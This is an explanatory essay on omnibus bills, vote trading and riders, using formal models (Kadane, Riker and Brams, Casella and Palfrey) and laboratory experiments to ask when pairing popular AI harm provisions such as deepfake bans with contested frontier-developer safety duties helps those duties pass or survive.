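# Omnibus Bills, Logrolling and Riders, and What They Imply for AI Legislation

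## What package bills, vote trades and riders are

An *omnibus bill* is a large package of measures from several policy areas, on which legislators cast a single vote. In 1950, the US Congress tried combining all of the next year's regular spending bills into one act to save time. It went back to separate bills the year after, returned to packages in 1982, and now funds most of the government through them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024), 147 of the 149 regular spending bills that became law for fiscal years 2012 to 2024 did so as part of a package.

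A bill's title is a poor guide to whether it is an omnibus bill, because sponsors can call a bill whatever they like and some very broad bills lack the label. In *Hitching a Ride*, a book on omnibus bills in Congress, Krutz (2001) therefore counts a major bill as omnibus if it spans at least three of 19 broad policy topics, or at least ten of 224 subtopics, and is also more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. A state bill on chatbots, deepfakes and AI developers might well fail that test, since it could fall under only one or two topics. It would still be a package whose parts members had to weigh against each other in one vote.

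The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2017 has most of the named parts of a package bill. Its *nucleus*, the widely supported core to which other measures are added, was 11 of that year's 12 regular spending bills. Congress added several bills unrelated to annual spending. One was the Health Benefits for Miners Act, which was meant to rescue a failing health plan for retired coal miners (Reynolds and Hanson, *Just How Unorthodox?*, 2023). It was a *hitchhiker bill*, one that a member introduces on its own and that becomes law as part of another. The spending act was its *vehicle*, a bill that members expect to pass and to which they attach other measures. Members also often use the annual defence authorization bill as a vehicle.

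Bills often become law by hitchhiking on other bills. Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) traced these hitchhikers through Congress in *More Effective Than We Thought*. In their LegBranch summary, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, they put the share at about half of all bills that become law. Hitchhikers don't have to be controversial. A nursing-home transparency bill with a Republican sponsor, developed over years by both parties, became law as part of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that no Republican voted for.

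A *rider* is a provision attached to a bill on a different subject. In November 2004, a lawmaker or an aide slipped a clause into a large spending bill that would have let two committee chairmen look at any American's tax returns. The Senate majority leader said he did not know who had put it there. A *logroll* is a vote trade that passes two or more measures that each lack a majority alone. For example, a member whose district wants a dam votes for farm subsidies in exchange for a farm-country member's vote for the dam, and both measures pass.

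### Logrolls and riders

Judges and scholars have often treated riders as a kind of logroll, because both make members decide several things with one vote. In a 2006 law article, *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, Gilbert argues that they work differently, because a logroll is an exchange of votes while a rider depends on someone's control of procedure.

Take a legislature of three members and three proposals. The numbers below give what each member gains or loses compared with no new law.

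| | A alone | B alone | C alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 20 | −2 | −3 | 15 |
| Member 2 | −3 | 20 | −2 | 15 |
| Member 3 | −2 | −3 | 20 | 15 |

Each proposal loses two to one if the members vote on it separately, but a package of all three passes unanimously, because each member loses a little on two proposals and gains a lot on the third. Members 1 and 2 could instead pass only A and B, in which case member 1 would gain 18, member 2 would gain 17 and member 3 would lose 5. This kind of logroll always leaves a majority better off, but the minority may lose heavily.

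Now take ten members, three of whom sit on the committee that controls both A and B.

| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary members | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Three committee members | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Everyone wants A, but B would lose seven to three on its own. The committee sends both to the floor as one bill. If the seven cannot strip B out, they vote for the package, because it gives them a gain of 1 and rejecting it gives them nothing. B becomes law, and the seven are worse off than if A had passed alone. They received nothing in exchange for their votes on B, since the committee's members wanted A anyway and made no concession by letting it through.

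The same figures show the limit on what can be added to a popular measure. The seven gain 5 from A and lose 4 from B, so the package passes. If they lost 6 from B, they would vote the package down and A would fail with it. B would then be a *killer amendment*, an addition that defeats a bill that would otherwise have passed.

Gilbert proposes a thought experiment to distinguish logrolls from riders, in which legislators vote separately on one component of a bill and keep any promises they have already made. A component of a logroll would still pass, because members who promised their votes would deliver them, but a rider would fail. The test is difficult to apply because members rarely announce their bargains. According to the law article *The Single-Subject Rule*, it is often hard to tell whether a law came from a logroll or whether a clause is a rider.

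The ordinary definition of a rider depends on subject, while Gilbert's depends on votes, so a clause can meet one definition and not the other. A clause that steers money to one favoured builder can look at home in a highway bill, yet it passes in the same way as B does in the example. Safety duties for AI developers can look equally at home in a bill about chatbots, because both concern AI. Whether the popular part of a bill is getting the contested part passed depends on how members would have voted on each separately.

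### Why members vote on the whole, and who fills the package

Members can escape the choice if they can amend the bill on the floor, or if the chamber allows *division of the question*, a procedure that gives parts of a package separate votes. Often they can do neither. In Congress, a closed rule bars members from amending a bill on the floor. Even where amendments are allowed, time runs short. Gilbert cites an estimate that state legislatures often pass 30 to 40 percent of a session's bills in its last week. Sending a package back to committee at that point may mean losing it.

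Members may also not know what they are voting on. Krutz recounts Senator John McCain's complaint that members could not see the 1998 budget package until the day before the final vote, when it lay in pieces around a cloakroom. Most members follow the debate over the nucleus and pay little attention to the attachments, which is part of why packages appeal to party leaders who want to pass a controversial measure.

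Presidents face much the same choice, because they must sign or veto a bill as a whole. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2018) describes as rare. In 1985 and 1986 Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and promised to veto a bill renewing it. Congressional leaders put the renewal into an omnibus bill with other parts that Reagan favoured, and he signed it. Most governors can strike individual items from spending bills, but when Gilbert wrote, only Washington State's governor could do so in other bills. A governor who likes only half of an AI bill would therefore usually have to accept or reject all of it.

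*Agenda control* is the power to decide which proposals reach a vote and in what combination. In Congress, party leaders hold most of this power over large spending bills. In *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* (Wilson Center, 2006), Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, compared these bills to the last train out of the station and wrote that leaders, rather than committee chairmen, have the final say over what gets aboard.

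Reynolds and Hanson found that leaders share control over the contents of a package more than this suggests. In ten interviews in 2019, mostly with congressional staff, they heard that leaders make the final decision but rarely add a bill unless the committee responsible for its subject has cleared it. Senior members of both parties in both chambers also have to agree. Most additions bring votes to the package. Some are partisan demands that the other side accepts in exchange for its own, which makes them look more like parts of a logroll than like riders.

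Ten insiders are a small sample, and they were describing spending bills that needed votes from both parties. A state legislature where one party holds a comfortable majority may not need the minority's votes, so a committee chair or leader there would have fewer people to satisfy when adding a contested clause to a popular bill.

### Harm provisions, frontier duties and two questions

AI legislation contains two kinds of rules with very different politics. A *harm provision* addresses a present, concrete injury, such as sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people, usually made with AI) or chatbots that endanger children. For example, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2.

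A *frontier duty* is an obligation on the developers of the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these *frontier developers* by how much computation they use to train a model, and the usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest of them to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and reduces the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. Other frontier duties require companies to report serious incidents or protect employees who raise concerns. These duties mostly address dangers that have not yet occurred, and the companies that bear the cost are few, rich and well represented by lobbyists.

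A bill that combines the two, as Connecticut's SB 5 did, therefore usually resembles the ten-member example more than the three-member one. The contested duty needs the popular harm provision, but the harm provision does not need the votes of people who care about frontier safety, so its supporters have little reason to trade for them.

There are exceptions. A frontier duty may have a majority in the legislature and still fail. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. In such a case the package has to get the duty past a veto, as it did for the Small Business Administration, rather than win votes in the chamber. Opponents may also win a real concession for accepting a duty, which makes the deal an exchange.

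Pairing frontier duties with other measures could affect their passage and their durability differently. *Durability* here means how long a law or provision lasts without major amendment, delay or repeal. Members who accept a duty only to get a child-safety law have no attachment to it and may help weaken it a year later. But repeal takes a new bill, which needs its own majority and its own place on the agenda.

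Formal models can be used to work out when a package should beat the status quo, given assumptions about what members want and what the rules allow, but they don't show how often real legislatures meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of vote trading because the experimenter sets each participant's stakes, though the setting is much simpler than a legislature. Survey experiments measure what the public thinks of a package, but legislators cast the votes. Roll-call records show how members voted on actual bills, but they don't record trades, so researchers have to infer them.

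Bill tracking, which compares texts to find where a proposal ended up, can show that attachment is a common route into law, but it is weaker evidence that attachment causes success. Nearly all the omnibus bills that Krutz identified became law, but leaders build packages they expect to pass and choose their contents accordingly. The natural comparison would be with bills that people tried and failed to attach, and Reynolds and Hanson point out that no list of those exists. Researchers could also compare states that restrict packages with states that don't, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

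Researchers can study survival by following laws over decades and estimating the *hazard rate*, the chance that a law still intact is amended or repealed in the next period. Such studies can show which features are associated with longer survival, but laws passed in packages may differ from other laws in ways that also affect how long they last. The AI packages of 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence on both questions, but they are few and too recent to show much about durability beyond whether opponents sought an early amendment.

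## What formal models predict about trading votes and bundling bills

Formal voting theorists largely agree about when a package can beat the status quo. They have disagreed for sixty years about whether the result is stable and whether trading votes does any good. Both problems arise even with three legislators and two measures.

### A logroll among three legislators

Say that measure X is a dam in member 1's district and Y is a road in member 2's.

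| | X alone | Y alone | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each measure fails two to one in a separate vote. If members 1 and 2 combine both measures in one bill, the bill passes two to one. Members 1 and 2 together gain 4 and member 3 loses 2, so the net gain for the three members is 2.

But member 1 would rather have X alone (3) than the package (2), and so would member 3, who loses 1 from X and 2 from the package. X alone therefore beats the package two to one. The package beats the status quo two to one, and the status quo beats X two to one. These preferences form a *cycle*, so whichever of the three the legislature adopts, some majority prefers another.

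In a cycle, the person who sets the order of votes can choose the result. Suppose the chamber votes between two options and the winner faces the third. If the chair starts with X against the status quo, the status quo wins and then loses to the package. If she starts with the package against the status quo, the package wins and then loses to X. If she starts with X against the package, X wins and then loses to the status quo. Members who look ahead are harder to steer. In the first order, member 3 can see that X would beat the package in the final vote, and so votes for X in the first round despite disliking it, and X wins. The chair can still get any of the three results from these members, but each result requires a different order than it would if they didn't look ahead.

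If each −1 becomes −2, members 1 and 2 still gain 1 each from the package, but member 3 loses 4. The package still passes two to one, although the total is now a loss of 2. Vote trading can pass measures that do more good than harm or more harm than good, because the traders don't have to consider anyone else's losses.

Vote trades can also fail because members break their promises. If the measures are voted on in sequence, member 1 can get X passed and then avoid a loss of 1 by voting against Y. Combining the measures in one bill with one vote removes that temptation. The prospect of future deals can also keep members honest. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of the theory by Casella and Macé (2020), describes a model in which patient members keep their bargains because colleagues would vote down the later measures of anyone who cheated.

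### Whether trading does any good

The modern debate began with Tullock's *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959). Buchanan and Tullock (1962) made the best-known case for trading in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They argue that a majority vote gives a passionate opponent of a measure the same weight as a mild supporter, and that both could gain if the opponent offered the supporter something else in return for voting against it. Trading changes the result only where a minority cares much more than the majority does.

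The chapter also describes how vote trading leads to overspending. A township of 100 farmers shares the cost of repairing local roads, and four or five farmers depend on each road. In separate referendums every repair fails, because more than 90 farmers would pay for a road they don't need. Once the farmers trade votes, each makes deals with about 50 others and the township repairs every road, but to a higher standard than the benefits justify. The parties to a deal weigh the benefits against their own taxes and ignore those of the 49 farmers outside it, so a repair can look worthwhile to them if it returns little more than half its cost. Any group of 51 can also break up, because the other 49 can win over two of its members by promising them very good roads.

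Tullock was nonetheless optimistic about vote trading. A *Condorcet winner* is an outcome that beats every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote, and the cycle above has none. According to Casella and Macé, Tullock claimed that trading will reach the Condorcet winner if there is one and end cycles if there isn't.

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that vote trading can leave every member worse off. In their example, three members face six measures, all of which would pass without trading and together leave each member 2 better off. Member 2 gains 2 from measure X but loses 4 from Y, while member 3 loses 4 from X and gains 2 from Y. If they agree to vote down both measures, the trade makes each of them 2 better off. It makes member 1, who would have gained 3 from each measure, 6 worse off. The other two pairs of members can make similar trades.

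| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades, all six measures pass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Members 2 and 3 trade, two measures fail | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Members 1 and 2 trade, two more fail | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Members 1 and 3 trade, the last two fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Riker and Brams's paradox of vote trading, each trade benefits the two members who make it, but together the trades leave everyone worse off than if nobody had traded. They thought occasional trading was probably beneficial and the danger came from trading systematically. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in another article called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox also holds when measures need unanimous consent. The paradox depends on members trading only in pairs, because all three members in the example could agree to cancel their trades and recover their losses.

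### When a trade implies a cycle

In the 1970s several theorists tried to work out whether vote trading always goes together with a cycle. They mostly assumed *separable* preferences, meaning that a member's view of one measure doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Under that assumption, Kadane (1972) proved in *On Division of the Question* that voting on each measure separately produces the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise produces an outcome in the cycle that beats everything outside it.

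The proof starts from the fact that any outcome other than the separate-vote outcome decides at least one measure against the wishes of the majority. A majority must prefer the same outcome with only that measure reversed, so no such outcome can be unbeatable. Reversing these measures one at a time creates a chain of majority votes that leads to the separate-vote outcome. If a majority also prefers some package to the separate-vote outcome, that preference closes the chain into a cycle. In the three-member example, one majority would drop Y from the package, another would drop X from what remained, and a third would then bring back the package. Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, argued for this link between logrolls and cycles.

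Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, works out who would have to support such a package. They form a *coalition of minorities*, most or all of whose members are on the losing side of some issue and care more about it than about the one where they are with the majority. He finds that such a coalition can't be larger than the group of members who are in the minority on at least one issue. Suppose 40 percent of members want each of two measures, and support for one is independent of support for the other. Then 64 percent want at least one of them, and a logroll is possible. If only 20 percent want each, the figure is 36 percent, which is short of a majority, so no logroll of those two measures can succeed. A logroll is therefore more likely to be possible when the measures would fail narrowly on their own or when few members support both.

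Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further than Bernholz and argued that the conditions for vote trading and for a cycle are logically the same. Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, disagreed. If no majority would give up a particular outcome for any other, separate votes will produce it, but members may still trade and reach a different outcome. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a trade. A package passes only if a majority prefers it, while a private deal needs only two members who gain.

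An example with five members, from Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, illustrates Schwartz's point.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Measure B | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Both measures pass three to two. Members 1, 2 and 5 also prefer having both to having neither, so passing both is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. Members 3 and 4 would rather have neither, so member 3 agrees to vote against B if member 4 votes against A, and both measures fail. Members 1 and 2 can then make a similar trade to vote for the measures, after which both pass again and no group of members can gain from another deal.

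Casella and Palfrey treat votes as ballots that members can permanently give away, and they prove that from any starting point some sequence of trades comes to an end. In a simple trade, a member gives up a vote on a minor issue to gain one on an issue that matters more to them. Because the number of votes is limited, such trades can't continue forever. Some trades break this pattern, such as those among larger groups or those that include votes that don't affect the result, so trading can still cycle forever if members keep choosing the wrong deals. If every profitable deal has some chance of happening, trading eventually stops.

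Their results support Tullock's second claim more than his first. Trading can always reach a stable outcome, and if groups of any size can trade, there is no other outcome that everyone would prefer. But with more than three members and more than two measures, the stable outcome may not be the Condorcet winner. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, a majority prefers passing three measures to any other combination, but only one passes after trading. Foresight doesn't solve this problem, as Casella and Macé report that there may be no stable outcome when traders anticipate all later deals. They conclude that vote trading improves on ordinary majority voting only under strong and usually special assumptions.

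### A popular AI provision and a contested duty

Suppose five legislators each gain 3 from a harm provision, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, and disagree about a frontier duty.

| | Harm provision | Frontier duty | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Member 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Member 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Member 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Member 5 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

In separate votes, the harm provision passes unanimously and the duty fails three to two. If the chamber can vote only on the two together, they pass four to one. But if any member can move to strike the duty, the motion will pass three to two with the support of members 3, 4 and 5. The chamber will then pass only the harm provision, as it would have in separate votes.

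This is an instance of a more general result. Kadane showed that if a chamber must vote separately on each change an amendment makes, a series of successful amendments can turn any package into the outcome that separate votes would produce, and no further amendment can defeat that outcome. A duty that lacks a majority can therefore pass with a harm provision only if someone with agenda control prevents members from separating the two.

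Agenda control can't get the package passed if members care too little about the popular part. If the harm provision is worth 0.5 to each member instead of 3, members 1 and 2 each gain 2.5 from the package, but members 3 and 4 each lose 0.5 and member 5 loses 3.5. The package then fails three to two, with the duty acting as a killer amendment.

Suppose a member gains *h* from the harm provision, loses *c* from the duty, and has no other way to get the provision. That member votes for the package if *h* is greater than *c*. The package can pass even if some opponents of the duty don't meet this condition. In the first version of the example, the duty's two supporters need only one more vote, and they get two.

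Usually there is some other way. Let *p* be the chance that the harm provision would pass separately after the package failed. Rejecting the package is then worth *p* × *h*, and an opponent accepts it only if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *h*.

With *h* at 3 and *c* at 1, members 3 and 4 accept the bundle as long as they put the chance of a separate bill below two-thirds. Strong support for a deepfake ban both helps and hurts the sponsor of a duty, because members will put up with more to get the ban, but someone is also more likely to bring it back without the duty.

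The chair's own preferences matter too. If she also gains 3 from the harm provision, she would do better to bring it back alone after the package fails than to let it die. Members 3 and 4 can work this out, so they will reject the package and wait. A threat to let the provision die would be more believable from a chair who cared only about the duty, or from one who brought up the package in the last days of a session.

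The duty's supporters, members 1 and 2, also take a risk by bundling. Separate votes guarantee them a gain of 3 each. The package gives them 5 each if it passes, but nothing if it fails and the harm provision fails with it. On these numbers, they should try the package only if they think its chance of passing is above 60 percent. If the harm provision had an even chance of being revived after a defeat, they could accept a chance of about 43 percent. The same prospect of revival would make opponents more willing to vote against the package.

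Packages can also fail because a different minority opposes each part. Kadane imagines three proposals, each of which takes a dollar from one of three voters and gives 30 cents to each of the others. Each proposal passes two to one, but all three together cost everyone 40 cents, so everyone would vote against a bill that combined them. Kadane thought something similar explained the results when US states tried to revise their constitutions between 1967 and 1969. Five states put their whole revision to voters as a single question, and voters rejected all five. Four others split theirs into a total of 37 questions, and voters approved 35.

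Nine states is a small sample, and the single-question revisions may have been more ambitious. But the mechanism is still a problem for a broad AI bill. If chatbot companies object to one clause and frontier developers to another, they have a reason to fight the bill together.

### What a chair can add, and what a veto changes

*Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) summarises earlier theory on how a chair's power from controlling the agenda depends on the number of issues. If the only issue is the size of a budget, the chair has to satisfy the median member. With several issues, a clever chair can get any outcome she wants if members don't look ahead, but members who do can limit her to a smaller range of outcomes.

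Their own model also lets the chair split policies into parts before combining them. In their main example, three voters face three policies, each of which gives one voter a payoff of 3 and the other two a payoff of −2 each. All three policies fail when voted on separately. They also fail as a single bill, because every voter would lose 1. But the chair can pass two of them by bundling only those two.

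She can do better by writing three bills that each contain half of two policies. Every bill gives two voters a gain of 0.5 and the third a loss of 2, so all three pass two to one. All three policies then become law, and every voter is 1 worse off. The voters would have unanimously rejected this result in a single vote.

Câmara and Eguia prove a more general version of this. If a majority would reject the chair's whole list in a single vote but would accept some part of it, her best plan leaves a majority of voters no better off than under the status quo. If a majority still stood to gain, she could add more of what she wanted until that gain was gone.

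In the AI example, members 3 and 4 have a net gain of 2 when the harm provision is worth 3, so a chair could add other clauses that reduce their gain by up to 2 before they turned against the bill. Slicing can also save a package that would otherwise fail. When the harm provision is worth only 0.5, those two members lose more from the full duty than they gain from the provision. If their loss shrinks in proportion to the duty's strength, any duty under half its original strength would keep their votes. A sponsor might weaken the duty by covering fewer companies or by keeping incident reports and dropping outside audits, although a duty cut in half could easily lose more than half of its value for safety.

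One of their results supports omnibus bills. If all voters rank the policies in the same order, they are at least as well off when the chair can offer only one bill as when she can offer several, because with several she can assemble a different majority for each. The usual argument for limiting a bill to one subject favors separate bills instead, since the limit is meant to stop a measure from passing because of support for others in the same bill.

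Under the same assumption, voters also do at least as well under a unanimity rule, which gives each of them a veto, as under any other voting rule. A governor's veto is a narrower protection because it requires only one more person's consent to the package. A governor who gains 3 from the harm provision and loses 1 from the duty will sign both if the alternative is neither, but one who loses 4 from the duty will not. A governor who expects the legislature to send back the harm provision in a separate bill has little reason to accept the duty.

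Pairing looks more promising when a duty already has a majority and the obstacle is the governor, as was broadly the case with California's SB 1047. If member 3's value for the duty changes from −1 to 1, the duty passes alone by three to two, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Joined to a harm provision worth 3, it passes four to one, enough to override. The package's supporters don't need to prevent amendments, because a motion to strike the duty would fail. But the governor can defeat the override by promising to sign the harm provision alone, because member 4 then gets 3 from waiting and only 2 from the package.

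Lobbies can sometimes block a bill too. Bellani, Fabella and Scervini, in *Strategic compromise, policy bundling and interest group power*, model a government that proposes a reform covering two policies and then fights an interest group over whether it becomes law. The government proposes less than it would like of the policy the group opposes, and more of the one the group wants. This kind of package is designed to weaken the opposition, whereas attaching a duty to a deepfake ban is meant to win over legislators who like the ban. For frontier developers, the attractive part might be *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter.

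### What the models leave out

These models generally assume that everyone knows what each member stands to gain or lose. In practice, a committee chair has to guess how much opposition to an attached measure a harm provision can overcome, and if she overestimates it, both measures fail. Casella and Palfrey's theory also assumes no uncertainty, and they report that participants in their laboratory experiment hoarded votes on the measures they cared about most, perhaps to protect themselves against other people's deals. They also point out that party ties may rule out some trades. A member of the minority party may vote against a package that suits her because her leaders want the majority to fail.

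Separable preferences are a doubtful assumption for AI legislation. A legislator might support a duty to report incidents only if the same bill protected the employees who would notice them, or might see less need for one AI rule once another was in place. Kadane's proof reverses one measure at a time and assumes that members' views of the rest stay the same, so it doesn't work for legislators like these.

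Attaching a duty can also change how much members want the rest of the bill. Developers who would have ignored a deepfake ban have a reason to lobby against it once it includes obligations for them. But a recorded vote against a child-safety bill may do a legislator political damage that outweighs the value she places on the bill's merits. *h* should include that damage, which makes a harm provision a stronger nucleus than its content alone would suggest. A vote to strike the duty does her much less damage because the child-safety provision would survive, which is another reason control over amendments is so important.

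Most of these models end when the bill passes. In the original five-member example, a later bill to repeal only the duty would pass three to two if it reached the floor, since the harm provision would no longer be at stake. The chair can keep that bill off the floor while she is in charge, and a governor who favours the duty can veto it. If the duty had a majority from the start and needed the package only to get past a veto, a repeal bill would lack a majority. If members' views stay the same, a duty that needed the package to win a majority should therefore be more vulnerable to repeal once the chair changes hands than one that already had a majority.

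## Experiments on vote trading and on public support for packages

Nobody knows a real legislator's stakes exactly, but experimenters can set participants' stakes by paying them according to which measures pass. This makes the laboratory a good place to see whether people make the trades that theory predicts and how those trades affect everyone else.

Few researchers have run experiments on vote trading. Casella and Macé call McKelvey and Ordeshook's *Vote trading* (1980) the pioneering study. Casella and Palfrey tested their theory in a laboratory study published in 2021, and the figures here come from its 2017 version. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform*, asked students to accept or reject a package without letting them bargain.

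| | McKelvey and Ordeshook | Casella and Palfrey | Fischbacher and Schudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 90 trials | 85 students | 219 students |
| Committee size | 3 or 5 | 5 | 3 |
| What members could trade | Votes on several measures, face to face | A vote on one measure for a vote on another, by computer | Nothing directly, but they could vote for each other's bills |
| Binding promises | In 18 of the trials | Yes | No |

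All three studies are about logrolls, and they show how well people make and keep deals and when people will turn down a package that would benefit them. They apply to AI packages only indirectly, because none of them lets a chair attach a contested measure to a popular one.

### When trades are binding

McKelvey and Ordeshook tested whether people would fall into Riker and Brams's paradox, in which a series of profitable trades leaves everyone worse off. In nine of the 18 trials with binding deals, the group first traded its way to an outcome that could have been better for some members without being worse for the others. Five of those groups later reached a better outcome, while the other four stayed where they were. Fischbacher and Schudy explain that some trials let members cancel a trade if everyone in it agreed. Groups reached the better outcome either by cancelling all their trades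 or by forming a majority that imposed the outcome it liked best.

The paradox can therefore happen to real people, but a group that can talk and cancel its deals often escapes it. Eighteen trials are too few to give a reliable rate. Any test also has to use stakes that make the paradox possible, so these results don't show how often a legislature would face such stakes.

Casella and Palfrey gave their committees two or three measures to trade over. These were the stakes in the version with two.

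| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 49 | −29 | −29 | 12 | −12 |
| Measure B | 12 | −12 | −49 | 29 | 49 |

A plus sign means the member wants the measure to pass, and a minus sign means the member wants it to fail. For each measure, members earned the number of points shown, ignoring the sign, if they got the outcome they wanted, and nothing if they didn't.

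Without trading, A fails three to two, B passes three to two, and the five members earn 160 points in total. Members 1 and 3 each lose on the measure they care about most. If member 1 agrees to vote against B in return for member 3's vote for A, both results flip. Member 1's earnings rise from 12 to 49 and member 3's from 29 to 49, but the committee's total falls to 122, mostly because member 5 drops from 61 points to zero. Members 2 and 4 can then restore the original result by making their own trade.

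Students posted offers on a screen for two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade. When someone accepted an offer, the student who had made it saw how the trade would change the result and could still back out, as students did about a third of the time. They completed 501 trades in 191 rounds, about 2.6 per round, close to the two to four the theory predicted.

The trades themselves fitted the theory less well. Only 17 to 26 percent, depending on the stakes, left both traders immediately better off, though random trading would have produced just 1 to 3 percent. More than 40 percent changed neither trader's earnings. Many students built up votes on the measures they cared about most, even when the extra votes made no difference to the result.

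This hoarding also made results harder to overturn. When a student trades for an extra vote on the winning side, that side's margin grows, and no single swap can then reverse the result. In all three versions of the experiment, the most common final result was the one the committee would have reached without trading. In one version the theory had predicted a different result, and the students seldom reached it.

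Students recognised most of the profitable deals. With two measures, 76 percent of committees stopped at a point where no two members could both gain from another trade, and with three measures 64 percent did. On average, students also ended with extra votes wherever the theory predicted they would buy and fewer wherever it predicted they would sell. But a single missed trade can change the result for all five members, so final results are much harder to predict than which votes each member will want.

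Results with higher total earnings were also more common, but this doesn't show that trading does any good, because Casella and Palfrey had chosen stakes under which the result without trading already gave the highest total. Trading could only match that total or lower it. The experiment therefore couldn't test Buchanan and Tullock's case for vote trading, which depends on a minority that cares much more than the majority does.

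In the vote-trading experiments McKelvey and Ordeshook report in *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, by contrast, when one outcome could beat every other in a majority vote, groups chose it less than half the time. These groups also moved away from the starting point more often than Casella and Palfrey's, possibly because they could talk and form larger coalitions, while Casella and Palfrey's participants could only swap single votes through a computer. Congress is closer to McKelvey and Ordeshook's setting, since party leaders can assemble a deal among dozens of members and put it in one bill.

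### When members have to trust each other

Legislators can't hand over their votes in advance. McKelvey and Ordeshook also ran trials in which pairs could not make binding deals. Participants discussed the measures openly, and any majority could then decide them by signing a card. McKelvey and Ordeshook found little sign of the paradox in these trials, and six of seven three-person groups agreed on an even-handed outcome.

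Results from larger groups were harder to explain. In 17 trials with groups of five, the results fitted a theory called the competitive solution, in which rival coalitions bid for members. But three years later, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1983), in *Some experimental results that fail to support the competitive solution*, reported that new experiments did not replicate this finding, and they withdrew much of their earlier enthusiasm for the theory. Results from a few dozen committees can easily depend on the particular stakes.

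Fischbacher and Schudy allowed neither discussion nor binding promises. Their committees had three members and three bills, and each bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 from each of the others. Each bill would lose two to one on its own, but all three together gave every member 2 points. The members first voted on the package, which needed unanimous consent. If anyone vetoed it, they voted on the bills one at a time by simple majority. Participants played 12 rounds, and the computer formed new committees each round so that nobody could build a reputation.

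Members who cared only about their own points would accept the package. In the separate votes, a member whose bill had already passed would have no reason to return a favour, so nobody would do one in the first place and all three bills would fail. The students behaved differently.

| | Open ballot | Secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages that failed | 158 of 252 (63%) | 97 of 204 (48%) |
| Vetoes by the member whose bill came first | 47% | 25% |
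| Vetoes by each of the other members | about 16% | about 20% |

With an open ballot, the member whose bill came first in the separate votes had good reason to block the package, because the other two often supported that bill hoping to get support for their own. After a package failed, 66 percent of members in the open ballot voted for at least one earlier bill that lost them points, compared with 37 percent in the secret ballot. These favours often went unreturned, as only 25 percent of the members whose own bill had passed in the open ballot then voted for a later one.

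The small average loss may explain why people kept doing favours at that rate. The owner of the second bill gave up 2 points by voting for the first bill and gained 6 if the first bill's owner returned the favour, so the vote broke even if that happened a third of the time. It happened 35 percent of the time. Taking everything into account, the second bill's owner lost an average of only 0.08 points by supporting the first bill, which was too little for most students to notice.

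Blocking the package earned the first member about 1.5 points more per round than accepting it, while the second member earned 0.6 points less and the third 3.7 less. The first members learned this as they played, and their veto rate rose from about 20 percent in the early rounds to about 70 percent in the late ones. Some of the others seem to have blamed them for the failure and supported the first bill a little less often, but blocking still earned the first members more than accepting.

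With an open ballot, the whole committee lost about 2.9 of the 6 points it would have gained when a package failed. With a secret ballot, fewer packages failed, but members then did each other fewer favours, and the committee lost about 4 points when a package failed. Across accepted and rejected packages, the average loss was slightly under 2 points with either ballot. Fischbacher and Schudy don't recommend secret voting as a remedy. Legislators' votes on bills are usually public, so the open-ballot results are more relevant.

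The result supports a prediction from the formal models that members will reject a package they like if they expect to get their favourite part of it some other way. The temptation should be stronger for an AI package. The student who blocked the package still needed someone else's vote to pass her own bill, whereas a legislator who mainly wants a ban on sexual deepfakes doesn't need to trade votes, because a majority already supports the ban on its own.

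But the unanimity rule made blocking much easier than it is in most legislatures. If two votes out of three had been enough to pass a package, and members had cast the same votes as they did under unanimity, only about 15 percent of the packages in the open ballot would have failed. This is a rough estimate, because members might have voted differently under another rule. The unanimity rule is more like a negotiation in which each party leader can refuse the whole deal, which Reynolds and Hanson's interviews suggest can happen with large spending bills in Congress.

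A small change to this design would test the AI case directly. All three members would gain 3 points from a popular bill, while a second bill would give one member 2 points and take 1 point from each of the others. A package of both bills would need two votes to pass. If the popular bill fails with the package, the two opponents of the second bill should accept the package and gain 2 points each. If the popular bill gets a separate vote after the package fails, they should reject the package and gain 3 points each. The difference in how often packages passed under the two rules would measure how much a sponsor gains from a credible threat that the popular bill won't get a separate vote.

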